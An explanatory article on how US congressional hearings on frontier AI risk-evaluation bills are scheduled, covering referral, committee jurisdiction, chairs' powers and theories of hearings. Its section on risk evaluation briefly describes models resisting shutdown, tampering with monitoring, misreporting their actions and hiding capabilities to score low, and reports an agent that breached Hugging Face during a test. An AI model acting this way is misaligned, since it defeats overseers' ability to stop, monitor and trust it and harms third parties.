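# Legislative hearings on frontier AI risk evaluation: how they are held and what determines whether they are scheduled

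## What a hearing is and what the proposed evaluation rules would require

In a congressional hearing, a committee of the United States House of Representatives or Senate takes testimony from invited witnesses, usually in public. Both chambers divide their work among permanent standing committees, which cover subjects such as commerce, banking or homeland security. Since 2023 members of Congress have introduced bills on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Many of these bills call for risk evaluation, or testing a system for dangerous capabilities or for behaviour that escapes its operators' control. Most have had no public hearing on their text.

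### The path of a bill and where it can stop

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill. That member is the bill's sponsor, and colleagues who formally add their names are cosponsors. The bill is then assigned to a committee, a step called referral. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide from Congress's nonpartisan research office, the Speaker of the House refers a bill to every committee whose jurisdiction (the subjects on which it may receive bills) covers some part of the text. The Senate normally refers a bill only to the committee responsible for its predominant subject. Neither rule clearly assigns AI to a particular committee. Bills on advanced AI have gone to the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Oversight Committee. In December 2026, lawmakers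 had still not decided whether to create a new Senate committee for AI, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

Many bills go no further than referral to a committee. A committee receives far more bills in a two-year Congress than it can study, and its chair, a member of the majority party, chooses which ones get formal attention. ProQuest's *Stage 3*, a legal-research guide to the committee stage, explains that a decision not to act kills a bill "just as effectively as a vote against it".

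If the chair takes up a bill, the committee may hold a hearing on it, but the Congressional Research Service notes that a bill can move forward without a hearing on its text or even its subject. A bill normally does need a markup, the session at which committee members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Committees rarely schedule a markup unless they expect a majority to vote yes, so a bill without enough support tends to fail by never appearing on the agenda. Subcommittees can hold their own hearings and markups, but only the full committee can send a bill to the full chamber.

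Even then the bill only joins a calendar, and many bills on the calendar never come up. In the House, the majority party's leaders decide which ones do, and most of those are taken up under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds vote. In the Senate, opponents can prolong debate until three-fifths of the senators, usually 60, vote to end it. A bill occasionally reaches the floor without committee action, which gives sponsors a reason to lobby party leaders directly. In September 2026, for example, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

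After one chamber passes a bill, the other must pass identical text, sometimes after the two exchange amendments. The President can then sign the bill or veto it, and Congress rarely reaches the two-thirds vote in each chamber needed to override a veto. A bill that has not become law when its two-year Congress ends expires, and a member must reintroduce it. The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, when control of both chambers passes from Republicans to Democrats. AI bills still in committee on that date will need new bill numbers, and their sponsors will have to persuade new chairs.

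### Six kinds of session

Members, reporters and campaigners use the word "hearing" for several different events. The differences matter most for what the event leaves behind.

| Session | What it is about | Testimony | Public record | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative hearing | The text of a named bill or draft | Often unsworn | Written statements, webcast, later a printed transcript | None on the bill; House members can move to issue subpoenas |
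| Non-legislative hearing | A subject, an agency or an incident | More often sworn, above all in investigations | Same as above | Same as above |
| Markup | The bill's wording | None | Amendments and votes; a written report usually follows approval | Yes, on amendments and on sending the bill to the chamber |
| Closed briefing | Whatever members or staff need explained | Informal | None | None |
| Roundtable | A subject | Unsworn | No official hearing record | None |
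| Unofficial or "shadow" hearing | A subject the majority will not take up | Unsworn | Whatever the hosts publish | None |

The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) sorts hearings into legislative, oversight, investigative and confirmation hearings (the last for the President's nominees) and notes that their purposes sometimes overlap. It also counts a hearing as legislative if a committee holds it to gather material for drafting a bill that no one has introduced yet. The table uses a narrower definition, under which a legislative hearing must concern a named bill or a discussion draft, meaning text that its sponsors publish for comment before they introduce it. This makes counting easier because one can check whether a given text was before the committee.

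Sources differ on when witnesses testify under oath. ProQuest's 2012 guide reserves the oath for investigative hearings, while the Congressional Research Service says only that witnesses in investigations are more likely to be sworn in. The House Oversight Committee appears to swear in witnesses routinely. In March 2026, Glenn Grothman, a Republican who chairs one of its subcommittees, explained to guests why they were at a roundtable instead of a normal formal hearing, where "you are all sworn in".

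Grothman's remark appears in the Oversight Democrats' *Republicans’ Loss of Operational Control of the Oversight Committee* (2026), a partisan memo by the committee's minority staff. The staff accuse the majority of replacing hearings with roundtables so that members cannot force votes on subpoenas, seven of which had succeeded since July 2025. Grothman gave a milder version of the same reason, saying that members of both parties interrupt hearings with motions on unrelated topics. On video the two formats look much alike, with members on the dais and invited witnesses below. The memo lists five subcommittee roundtables for 2026, including one on April 16 about AI and American power. It also complains that roundtables leave "no official record." They do lack the formal record of a hearing, but the memo's own footnote cites a committee web page for Grothman's words.

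Outsiders find it harder to tell whether a closed session is a hearing or a briefing, which is an informal meeting where officials, experts or companies inform members and staff. House and Senate rules keep hearings open unless a committee meets set conditions for closing them, and a closed hearing is still a hearing under the rules. The U.S. Senate's *Frequently Asked Questions about Committees* describes closed meetings as rare and usually about national security. In the first week of December 2026, lawmakers questioned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, once in private and once in public about a personal relationship that had raised fears of advanced chips reaching China. The Associated Press called both sessions hearings.

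Minority members do not chair committees, so some hold events of their own. Lead Stories' *Congressional Democrats Did NOT Hold a Self-Described 'Shadow Government' Hearing* (2025) defines a shadow hearing as one that involves members of only one party. *With ‘shadow hearings,’ Democrats counterprogram the right* (Tani, 2025) describes the Democratic ones of that year as essentially press conferences staged to look like committee hearings. News reports do not always distinguish these events from official hearings. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, "hosted a hearing" on surveillance AI in September 2026. Republicans chaired every House committee at the time, so the event was probably unofficial, but the report does not say.

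### What risk evaluation tests

Evaluators ask what a frontier model can do and whether it stays within the limits its operators set.

A hacking test is a simple example of a dangerous-capability test. Evaluators build a practice network with a security flaw, isolate it from other networks, and instruct the model to break in. They repeat the exercise and record how far the model gets without human help. They use the score to estimate how much the model could help someone attack a real network.

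For a loss-of-control test, evaluators might give the model a routine task in a simulated office, then have its supervisor order it to stop halfway. They watch whether it stops, and whether it tampers with the monitoring software or gives a false account of what it did. Any misbehaviour comes from the model, since nobody has told it to misbehave. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, a bill by Hawley and Blumenthal, includes a system that subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms among its "loss-of-control" scenarios. It also includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which, read literally, covers an ordinary software error that an operator could easily fix. Loss of control usually has a narrower meaning, in which the system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it.

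Each test affects how far one can trust the other. The same bill defines "scheming behavior" to include an AI system's hiding its true capabilities. A model that did so would deliberately score low on the hacking test, so a low score is reassuring only if the model was trying. Tests can also cause the harm they are meant to measure. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI, during an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

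### Five things the proposals ask for

Of the proposed requirements, government testing before release is the closest to the phrase "risk evaluation". S. 2938 would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to release an advanced system unless they take part, with a fine of at least $1 million a day. Under the U.S. Senate text, developers must give the programme whatever information it needs, but no clause requires the model to pass. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* described the bill more strictly, as a bar on release until a model meets safety criteria. Jayapal's proposal, a published framework and not yet a bill, would make high-risk systems wait for federal approval. Senator Maria Cantwell, the ranking member (senior minority-party member) of the Senate Commerce Committee, also proposed a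 federal testing role in October 2026, in a framework covered in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require large developers to write and publish a safety framework and to pay an independent private auditor to check each year whether they follow it. The largest developers would also have to retain a government-licensed verifier with continuous access to their records. These terms come from the *Section-by-Section Summary* published by Rep. Trahan's office (2026).

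Rules on disclosure and incident reporting require less. Developers must publish what they know about a model's capabilities and risks, and must tell the government about serious incidents, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control. The rules don't require outside testing, so the quality of the evaluation depends on the company.

Other proposals would let officials halt a model. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A power to halt models depends on evaluation because officials need some evidence of danger before they use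 it.

The strictest proposal is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar. It would ban developing or deploying AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause work on advanced AI until a new federal regulator is running. *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, in The Standard, reports that the House version would apply the pause to any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act both start to apply at 10²⁶, ten times higher, so the pause would cover many more models.

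A single bill can contain several of these demands. The FRONTIER Act combines audits, disclosure, incident reports and emergency halt orders, and the ban bill would also create rules for reviewing models. One hearing on the FRONTIER Act would therefore bring three of the five ideas before lawmakers. The act would also bar states from adding certain rules of their own. Witnesses could spend the whole hearing on this preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, and say little about testing.

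### Three answers to one question

Whether Congress has held a hearing on evaluating frontier AI depends on what one counts. One can count hearings on the text of a particular bill, on AI risk, or on an incident, such as a breach by a company's model. The Lugar Center, a Washington nonprofit, sorts hearings in much the same way for its index of congressional oversight. The categories in its *Category Descriptions* include legislation, fact-finding with outside experts, and misconduct or failures in the private sector. The legislative category covers laws "still on the drawing board", so it will show more hearings than a count limited to hearings on a particular bill's text.

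A hypothetical bill, the Model Testing Act, would send every frontier model to a government laboratory before release. A senator introduces it in February. The Senate refers it to the Commerce Committee, whose chair takes no action on it. The sponsor chairs a subcommittee of a different committee, and in May invites three researchers to testify there about AI systems that resist shutdown. One of them praises the bill. In August a company's model breaks into another firm's network, and a third committee questions the company's chief executive under oath. In October the sponsor and four colleagues from the same party interview two former employees in a borrowed room at the Capitol and post the video.

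If a reporter asks in November whether there has been a hearing, the answer depends on the kind of hearing. There was one on the subject in May and one on an incident in August, but there has been none on the bill. The October event does not count as any of these, even if more people watched it than the other two sessions combined.

Suppose the Commerce chair then relents and takes testimony on the Model Testing Act and six other AI bills in a single morning. The answer for the Act becomes yes, although the senators may have spent only a few minutes on it. If the chair instead skips the hearing and the committee marks up and approves the Act, the answer stays no, even though the Act has advanced further than it would have with a hearing alone.

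A session similar to the May hearing took place on September 30, 2026. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, told a Senate subcommittee, with Hawley presiding, that companies were racing to build AI better than the best humans at everything (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, 2026). The subcommittee's title covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. It is not part of the Commerce Committee, which had received Hawley's bill, S. 2938, a year earlier. The session therefore counts as a hearing on the subject but not on the bill. Kokotajlo also spoke about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it could also be counted as an incident hearing.

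## What the rules of Congress say about calling a hearing

The U.S. House of Representatives states in its procedural guide that a committee "is not required to act on a measure". A bill's prospects therefore depend heavily on which committee gets it, and then on how much that committee's chair can do alone.

House rules last for one Congress. The House adopted the current set on January 3, 2025, and the new House will adopt its own in January 2027. By custom, it readopts the old rules with specific amendments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)*. Most of the House procedure below should therefore survive the change of majority. The Senate's rules carry over from one Congress to the next.

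### Who refers a bill, and on what grounds

The Speaker refers bills according to House Rule X, which lists each committee's subjects. Since 1995, the Speaker has had to name one committee as primary when a bill falls under several, though the House added an exception for extraordinary circumstances in 2003. Senate Rule XVII bases referral on a bill's predominant subject.

The Speaker rarely chooses personally which committee receives a bill. David King (1994) found in *The Nature of Congressional Committee Jurisdictions* that parliamentarians, the unelected lawyers who advise each chamber on procedure, refer the bills. If no committee clearly has jurisdiction over a subject, they go by "the weight of the bill" and choose the committee whose existing work is closest to what the bill mostly does. That choice is then a binding precedent for later bills on the subject. King calls the subjects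 a committee has under the written rules its statutory jurisdiction, and those it has gained through referrals its common law jurisdiction.

A committee that thinks a bill was wrongly sent to another committee can ask for it back, but it has to act quickly. According to the notes in the U.S. *Rules of the House of Representatives*, the committee claiming the bill must authorise the motion to move it, and members may not debate that motion. The House usually moves a bill by unanimous consent instead. If nobody corrects a mistaken referral of a public bill, the committee that holds the bill gains jurisdiction over it.

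To measure how much committees gain this way, King sorted 2,534 hearings that the House Commerce Committee held between 1947 and 1990 into 221 topics. He marked each topic as covered by the written rules or resting on an earlier referral, and chose the written rules when in doubt. Just after Congress rewrote the committee lists in 1946, more than 90% of the committee's activity on referred bills, measured in printed pages of hearings, was on subjects in its written rules. By 1974, more than a third was on other subjects. Over the whole period, the committee received bills on 133 issues that enlarged its jurisdiction, about three a year. In 110 of those cases, the new issue came up alongside a bill on something the committee already handled.

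The committee gained authority over health policy through such a chain. In the 1790s it handled bills on shipping, which came to include quarantine at seaports. Congress created a hospital service for ports, and the service later built hospitals along rivers where steamboat boilers kept exploding. When yellow fever and cholera spread, no other federal body could respond. By the end of the nineteenth century the committee had broad authority over health, although the rules did not include it until 1946.

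King chose to study the Commerce Committee because people on Capitol Hill considered it the most expansive committee in the House. He reasoned that if jurisdictions did not change there, they would not change anywhere. His figures show that a committee can acquire subjects through referrals, but not how often an ordinary committee does so. He also argues that a committee needs a plausible link between the new subject and its old ones, which favours committees that already cover broad subjects.

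King found that committees rarely take established subjects from one another and instead fight over new ones, or old ones that events have redefined. Frontier AI fits this pattern. An AI agent that breaks into another company's network could be a matter of interstate commerce, cybersecurity or crime, and each description suits a different committee. Holding a hearing doesn't by itself decide which committee gets the subject. Only bill referrals set precedents, which is why King left oversight hearings with no referred bill out of his data. The session on AI that Senator Hawley chaired in September 2026 therefore gave his committee no procedural claim to the next bill on testing.

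Creating a new committee is hard. In 1980 a House panel proposed moving energy policy into a single new committee. John Dingell, whose Commerce subcommittee had been collecting energy bills since 1975, led other chairs in defeating the plan on the floor. The House then wrote Commerce's existing claims to energy bills into its rules. King found that the 1946 and 1974 reforms also mostly wrote existing referral practice into the rules. Senators who want an AI committee will probably meet similar resistance from chairs who already hold AI bills.

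### How drafting steers a bill

Sponsors know how parliamentarians decide which committee gets a bill, so they write their bills accordingly. In a bill requiring the government to test frontier models before release, for example, the choice of agency would change which committee has the best claim, even if the tests stayed the same.

| What the draft contains | Strongest claim in the House | Strongest claim in the Senate |
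|---|---|---|
| The Energy Department runs the tests | Energy and Commerce, for the department's general management; Science, Space, and Technology, for energy research | Energy and Natural Resources |
| The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, runs the tests | Science, Space, and Technology | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| The Homeland Security Department can order a shutdown | Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
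| Companies must test their own models, with no agency named | Energy and Commerce, for interstate commerce | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |

A committee's name can be a poor guide to its jurisdiction. The House Energy and Commerce Committee oversees the general management of the Energy Department, but in 1958 the House moved jurisdiction over the Commerce Department's standards bureau, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to the Science Committee. A bill that assigns the testing to the Commerce Department may therefore not go to Energy and Commerce.

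When a bill names a department, the committee that oversees that department has a stronger claim to the bill but isn't guaranteed to get it. S. 2938 puts its testing programme in the Energy Department, yet the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee. This is consistent with a rule that assigns bills by their predominant subject, since most of the bill's duties fall on AI developers.

When a House bill went to several committees in King's time, each worked only on the parts within its own subjects. King reports that in the 98th Congress (1983–1984) the House passed 7.2% of the measures it had referred jointly, against nearly 17% of those it had sent to one committee. This doesn't prove that adding a committee makes a bill less likely to pass, because bills sent to several committees tend to be complicated and to attract more opponents. One parliamentarian told King that many were "dead on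 arrival anyway", so sharing them did no harm. The figures also predate the 1995 requirement for a primary committee. Still, a sponsor who mainly wants a hearing has reason to keep the draft within the subjects of one committee with a sympathetic chair.

### What the chair decides

The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Chairs* (2016) lists the chair's powers to set the committee's agenda, call hearings, choose the witnesses and decide the order in which they speak. *House Standing Committees' Rules on Legislative Activities* (Koempel and Schneider, 2016) describes an earlier, less visible screening in which the majority's committee leaders and their staff, perhaps with party leaders, pick out the few bills that deserve more attention. It adds that a committee may hold its hearing on a policy issue or a draft and write the bill for markup afterwards. An AI bill could therefore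 draw on a hearing held before the bill was written.

Once the chair wants a hearing, the procedure is easy. Two members are enough to take testimony, whereas most House committees need a third of their members for an ordinary markup vote and all of them need a majority to send a bill to the House. Clause 2(g)(3) of House Rule XI requires the chair to announce the date, place and subject at least a week ahead. The committee can shorten that period by a vote, or the chair can shorten it if the ranking member agrees there is good cause. Senate Rule XXVI also requires a week's notice, except for good cause. A chair could therefore hold a hearing about ten days after an AI incident without having to shorten the notice period.

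The notice must state the hearing's subject, which need not be a bill. A House chair meets this requirement by announcing a hearing on AI and national security, even if a dozen AI bills are pending in the same committee. The rule for markups is stricter and requires the chair to publish the bill's text at least 24 hours beforehand.

Members have few remedies if a chair breaks the rules for hearings. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) explains that the House leaves each committee to interpret its own rules, so members ordinarily cannot object on the floor when one is broken. They can object on the floor to a violation of a House rule on hearings, but only if they sit on the committee that reported the bill, someone objected in time, and the committee handled that objection improperly.

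Witnesses in the House submit written statements in advance. Those who don't represent a government must also disclose federal grants and contracts from the past 36 months that relate to the subject, along with related payments from foreign governments. These rules matter for hearings on AI evaluation because the same few organisations test models for agencies and for developers. A researcher who tests models under a federal contract must disclose its amount and source. A researcher who tests them for an AI company need not report the fee, but must disclose any role as a director, officer or adviser of the company.

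The one firm limit on the chair's control over witnesses is clause 2(j)(1) of Rule XI, which lets the minority members choose the witnesses for at least one day of a hearing if a majority of them ask before it ends. Some committees treat this right as satisfied if the chair lets the minority call one witness on the main panel, so the minority may get one critic on a panel of company executives instead of a full day of its own witnesses.

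### What a subcommittee chair can do alone

Subcommittee chairs often have more time for a specialised subject than the full committee's chair, and may care more about it. But in the House, a subcommittee is subject to the full committee's authority and direction. The full committee's majority, acting through its chair, decides which subjects a subcommittee covers and whether it can mark up bills or only hold hearings. The full committee's chair also decides whether the subcommittee can hire its own staff or must borrow them.

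Some committees make a subcommittee chair consult the full chair, the subcommittee's ranking member and the other subcommittee chairs before announcing a hearing. Some require the full chair to refer bills to subcommittees, while others let the chair keep them. A sympathetic subcommittee chair can therefore usually arrange a hearing on AI risk in general if the full chair doesn't object, but a hearing on a particular bill is harder to arrange if the full chair has kept the bill.

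### Ways around an unwilling chair

The rules also provide for members whom a chair has refused. The thresholds vary from one senator to two-thirds of the House.

| Route | Where it comes from | What it takes | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special meeting | House Rule XI, clause 2(c)(2); Senate Rule XXVI, paragraph 3 | Three committee members to ask; a majority of the committee if the chair refuses | A committee meeting on the named bill |
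| Minority witnesses | House Rule XI, clause 2(j)(1); Senate Rule XXVI, paragraph 4 | A majority of the committee's minority members | A day of witnesses at a hearing the chair has already called |
| Discharge petition | House Rule XV, clause 2 | 218 signatures, after 30 legislative days in committee | A House vote on taking the bill from the committee |
| Consensus Calendar | House Rule XV, clause 7 | 290 cosponsors, held for 25 legislative days | A place in line for the House floor |
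| Bypassing committee | Senate Rule XIV, paragraph 4 | One senator's objection, after two readings | A place on the Senate's calendar |
| Must-pass bill | Ordinary amendment and negotiation | A successful amendment, or the agreement of the negotiators | Passage as part of a larger law |

In the House, three committee members can file a written request for a special meeting. The chair then has three days to schedule the meeting, which must take place within seven days of the filing. If the chair doesn't schedule it, a majority of the committee can set the date and hour. On a committee of 45 with 25 majority-party members, all 20 minority members would need three majority-party colleagues to sign against their own chair. Rule XI treats hearings and meetings separately, so the signers would get a business meeting, at which they could mark up a bill or try to order a hearing. The Congressional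 Research Service's account of the procedure gives no example of its use, but the procedure may still have influence, because a chair who expects 23 signatures has good reason to schedule something first.

Some committees' rules offer a milder option than calling a special meeting. The House Agriculture Committee lets a majority of its members place items on the agenda of its regular monthly meeting, according to the House Committee on Rules' *Rules Adopted by the Committees of the House of Representatives* (2025). Calling a special meeting also takes a majority.

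The best-known route is the discharge petition, which skips the committee. A member can file one after a bill has spent 30 legislative days in committee. This can take two months or more, because a legislative day is normally a day on which the House sits. Once 218 members have signed, the petition stays on a calendar for seven more legislative days. A signer can then call it up, and the House debates the motion for 20 minutes before voting. A related version removes a resolution from the Rules Committee, so the sponsors can set the terms of debate.

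A majority-party member who signs a discharge petition defies their own party's leaders, and the signatures are public. Before 1993, the House kept the names secret until a petition succeeded. Now campaigners and party leaders can both see who has signed and who hasn't.

The notes to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* record two petitions that reached 218 signatures in the 118th Congress, both in 2024. Three others, in 1992, 1994 and 2015, got every signature on the day of filing, which suggests that their organisers had built the coalition beforehand. The notes don't count the petitions that failed, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. In the 119th Congress, a petition on releasing the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein reached 218 in November 2025 with a handful of Republican signatures, against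 the wishes of the Republican leadership.

The Consensus Calendar requires more support and is less certain to bring a bill to the floor. A bill needs 290 cosponsors, or two-thirds of the House, which is also the share needed to pass a bill under the fast procedure known as suspension of the rules. The House is supposed to take up a bill from this calendar each week, but it has set that requirement aside before, as in July 2022. The requirement also lapses after September 30 of an election year, so it cannot help an AI bill in the last months of the 119th Congress. It is much simpler for the Speaker to use suspension, which lets the House pass a bill that no committee has reported, or even one that nobody has introduced. Sponsors can't use this route on their own because the Speaker decides which motions to allow.

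In the Senate, bypassing committee is nearly automatic. If a senator objects to further proceedings after a bill's second reading, the bill goes directly on the calendar. Senate leaders routinely do this with bills they want to keep ready for the floor. The objection lets a sponsor avoid the committee chair, but the majority leader must still call up the bill and enough senators must vote to end debate. Hawley and Blumenthal would still have had to press the leadership for a vote if their bill had started on the calendar.

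Sponsors can also attach their text as a rider to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence authorisation. A rider can become law without any committee having heard a witness on its wording. Adding one is easier in the Senate, which generally allows amendments on unrelated subjects, than in the House, which generally forbids them. An unwilling chair may still have some influence, because negotiators normally consult the committees whose subjects a rider touches. Successful riders are hard to count because one may combine rewritten parts of several bills.

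Most of these routes do not lead to a hearing. Only the minority's day of witnesses guarantees testimony, and it requires the chair to have already called a hearing. A sponsor who wants a hearing on the text of a bill therefore needs the chair's consent or a majority of the committee. This makes it possible to name the few people who could schedule a hearing on any given AI bill, but not to predict which of them will. Every House committee has worked under the same Rule XI since January 2025, so the rule cannot explain why one chair holds a hearing on a bill and another declines to hold one on a similar bill.

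## Theories of why a chair schedules a hearing

A hearing takes staff time, a slot on the committee's calendar and hours that members could spend on something else. Political scientists disagree about what a chair gains from holding one. Most of their theories address broader questions, such as why legislatures have committees or how Congress controls federal agencies, so their implications for hearings must be inferred.

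### Keeping divisive bills off the floor

Cox and McCubbins, two political scientists, describe the majority party in the House as a cartel. Voters judge candidates partly by their party's reputation, so members protect that reputation by giving a few colleagues control over which bills come to a vote. Smith, Roberts and Vander Wielen (2012) list the main holders of that power as the committee chairs, the Speaker and the Rules Committee. The party expects them to hold back any bill that most of its members dislike. Cox and McCubbins argue that the House majority has worked this way since it adopted Speaker Thomas Reed's rules in 1890.

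Political scientists call it a "roll" when a bill passes even though most of the majority party voted against it. A hearing can't cause a roll because nobody votes on the bill there, but it gives the bill publicity and a record to build on. A chair who acts for the party should therefore refuse a hearing to a bill that would split the majority, even if a majority-party member sponsored it.

According to Evans's research review, *Congressional Committees*, Cox and McCubbins expect chairs to do more of this blocking on their own when the majority is divided. A bill on testing frontier models could therefore die in committee without any instruction from the Speaker. The same bill, after being ignored, could also get a hearing when Democrats take over the chairs in January 2027, even with no change in AI itself, if Democrats agree on it more than Republicans did.

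Party control may not explain why a chair blocks a bill. Members of a party tend to agree with one another, so a chair who followed only personal opinion would block many of the same bills. *Party Power or Preferences*, by Cox, Kousser and McCubbins, tests the two explanations by studying state legislatures that changed their agenda rules without a large change in membership. Where the majority had agenda controls, it suffered fewer rolls and the minority suffered more. This is good evidence that the rules affect votes, but weaker evidence about hearings, since a party can allow testimony on a bill it never intends to pass.

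### Finding out what a policy would do

Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision Making and Standing Committees*, model a committee and the floor (the full chamber, voting by majority rule). Neither can be sure what a policy will do without studying it, which takes effort. The floor saves effort by letting the committee specialise. In return, it may protect the committee's bills, for example by limiting amendments.

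One theory is that a chair holds a hearing when members are unsure about a policy and can still change the text. Frontier AI seems to fit, since few members could judge without help whether a hacking test measures anything useful. The theory also implies that the committee with the most knowledge of the subject is more likely to hold the hearing, regardless of the sponsor's party.

*Hearings on the Hill* (Ban, Park and You, 2024) argues that chairs want different things from witnesses in legislative and non-legislative hearings. A chair with no bill before the committee has not yet taken a public position, so can ask experts open questions. Once there is a bill, the chair wants witnesses who will show that it has support and help it pass. The book's data on testimony fit this pattern. A committee that wants to learn about evaluations would therefore do better to hold its hearing before it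 settles on the text of a bill.

The same book describes a Senate Judiciary hearing on AI in September 2023. Senator Blumenthal, who then chaired the subcommittee on technology, told the witnesses that he could tie proposals in his legislative framework to specific comments by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and others. Although this suggests he learned from those comments, he already had the framework, and a senator who was only collecting support for it could have said much the same.

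Critics of the informational theory point out that committees often don't resemble the chamber they are supposed to inform. Krehbiel compared interest groups' ratings of members in 1985–1986 and found that most House committees were close to the House as a whole, though Armed Services was a clear exception. Evans reports that other scholars found more bias when they looked at members' constituencies instead of their votes. For example, senators on the agriculture panels came from states with stronger farm interests. Votes can hide such differences because members trade votes, so a senator with no constituents who farm may still vote for a farm bill.

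A biased committee can still be useful. *Legislative Committees as Information Intermediaries* models a committee that must get its information from a lobbyist who has their own interests. Depending on the lobbyist's bias, the legislature sometimes does best by appointing a biased committee too. Something similar could apply to AI, where companies know the most about their own AI models, depending on how far their interests differ from the chamber's.

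Another objection, which is harder to answer, is that members often leave a hearing with the opinions they brought to it. Ralph Huitt observed this in the Senate Banking Committee's 1946 hearings on price controls, and the pattern is familiar from more recent hearings. If the chair has already decided what to think, it is unclear why the chair would hold a hearing to gather testimony.

### Paying to be believed

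In *Information and Congressional Hearings* (a 1998 working paper, published in a journal in 2000), Diermeier and Feddersen argue that hearings may inform the floor rather than the committee. They show that this can happen even if the committee has extreme views, as long as hearings are costly and testimony is somewhat informative. The decision to hold a hearing can itself be informative.

A simplified example shows how. Suppose a committee has a bill that is either good or bad from the floor's point of view. The floor initially thinks there is a 40% chance that the bill is good, and it will pass the bill only if it thinks the chance is at least 50%. The committee knows whether the bill is good. It gains 10 if a good bill passes, 3 if a bad one passes, and nothing if the bill fails, so it wants the bill to pass either way.

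| If the bill passes | Good bill | Bad bill |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's gain before the cost of a hearing | 10 | 3 |
| Gain after a hearing that costs 5 | 5 | −2 |
| Gain after a hearing that costs 2 | 8 | 1 |

Without a hearing, the floor votes against the bill because 40% is below its threshold. The committee can't change this by praising the bill, because it would also praise a bad one.

Now suppose holding a hearing reduces the committee's payoff by 5. A committee with a good bill still gains 5 if the hearing gets the bill passed, but a committee with a bad bill would lose 2, so it doesn't hold one. The floor can work this out, so it passes a bill that gets a hearing and concludes that a bill without one is bad. It needs to know only how much the hearing reduced the committee's payoff, and doesn't have to listen to the witnesses.

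If a hearing costs 2, it no longer separates good bills from bad ones, because a committee with a bad bill would also hold one to gain 3. If both kinds of committee held hearings, the floor would again see a 40% chance that a bill is good and would vote no, so neither would have a reason to hold one. There is also an in-between outcome in which a committee with a bad bill holds a hearing two times in three. Exactly half the bills that get a hearing are then good, and the floor passes some of them. It passes as many bad bills as good ones, so on average it does no better than if it had rejected them all. In this example, hearings separate good bills from bad ones only if they cost more than 3 and less than 10.

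The example implies that other members learn little from a bill's inclusion in a crowded hearing. If a chair takes testimony on seven AI bills in one morning, and the morning is valued at 5, the committee has given up less than 1 per bill. Members would learn more from a full hearing on a single bill, held by a chair with many other things to do.

The main weakness of the signalling account is that members may enjoy hearings. If television coverage is worth 3 to the committee whatever the quality of the bill, the net burden of holding a hearing falls from 5 to 2, and the floor can no longer rely on the hearing as a signal of the bill's quality. This could easily be true of AI hearings with famous executives.

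Here the content of the testimony matters. Suppose the hearing costs 2 but there is an even chance that a witness will expose a bad bill. A committee with a bad bill then expects to gain only 1.5, less than the hearing costs, so a hearing again reassures the floor that the bill is good. For this to work, someone on the panel must be willing and able to find the flaws. The minority's right to call witnesses and invitations to independent researchers who have tested models themselves would both help.

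### Getting credit for a position

In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), David Mayhew assumed that members of Congress want above all to be re-elected. He argued that they pursue this by advertising their names, claiming credit for benefits, and taking positions. Voters may reward a member for a position even if it never becomes law, so the member has less reason to do the slow work of passing a bill.

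This gives a chair a reason to hold a hearing even without a bill, when there is no text to defend or attack. The chair can condemn AI companies without deciding whether a government laboratory or a private auditor should test their models. The same idea applies to oversight of agencies, which *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) describes as both a symbol and a signal.

Park, in *A Lab Experiment on Committee Hearings*, combined the desires for publicity and information in one model and tested it on 135 students in New York. Students played in groups of three, as a committee chair, a minority member and a "principal" who represented the full chamber. A computer hid a prize in one of two boxes. The chair could pay for a hearing, in which the chair called two witnesses and the minority member called one. Some witnesses always named the chair's preferred box, and others always named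 the minority member's. Neutral witnesses named the correct box 80% of the time. The principal then chose a box. In some versions, the committee members earned extra points for each partisan witness they called, to represent the political benefit of posturing.

When the members wanted the same thing and got nothing for posturing, chairs held hearings 94% of the time, and nearly all the witnesses were neutral. When the members' interests were completely opposed and each partisan witness earned 20 points, chairs held hearings 98% of the time, but on average only 0.4 of the three witnesses were neutral. Hearings were about as frequent but much less useful, so a count of AI hearings could be misleading about how much Congress has learned.

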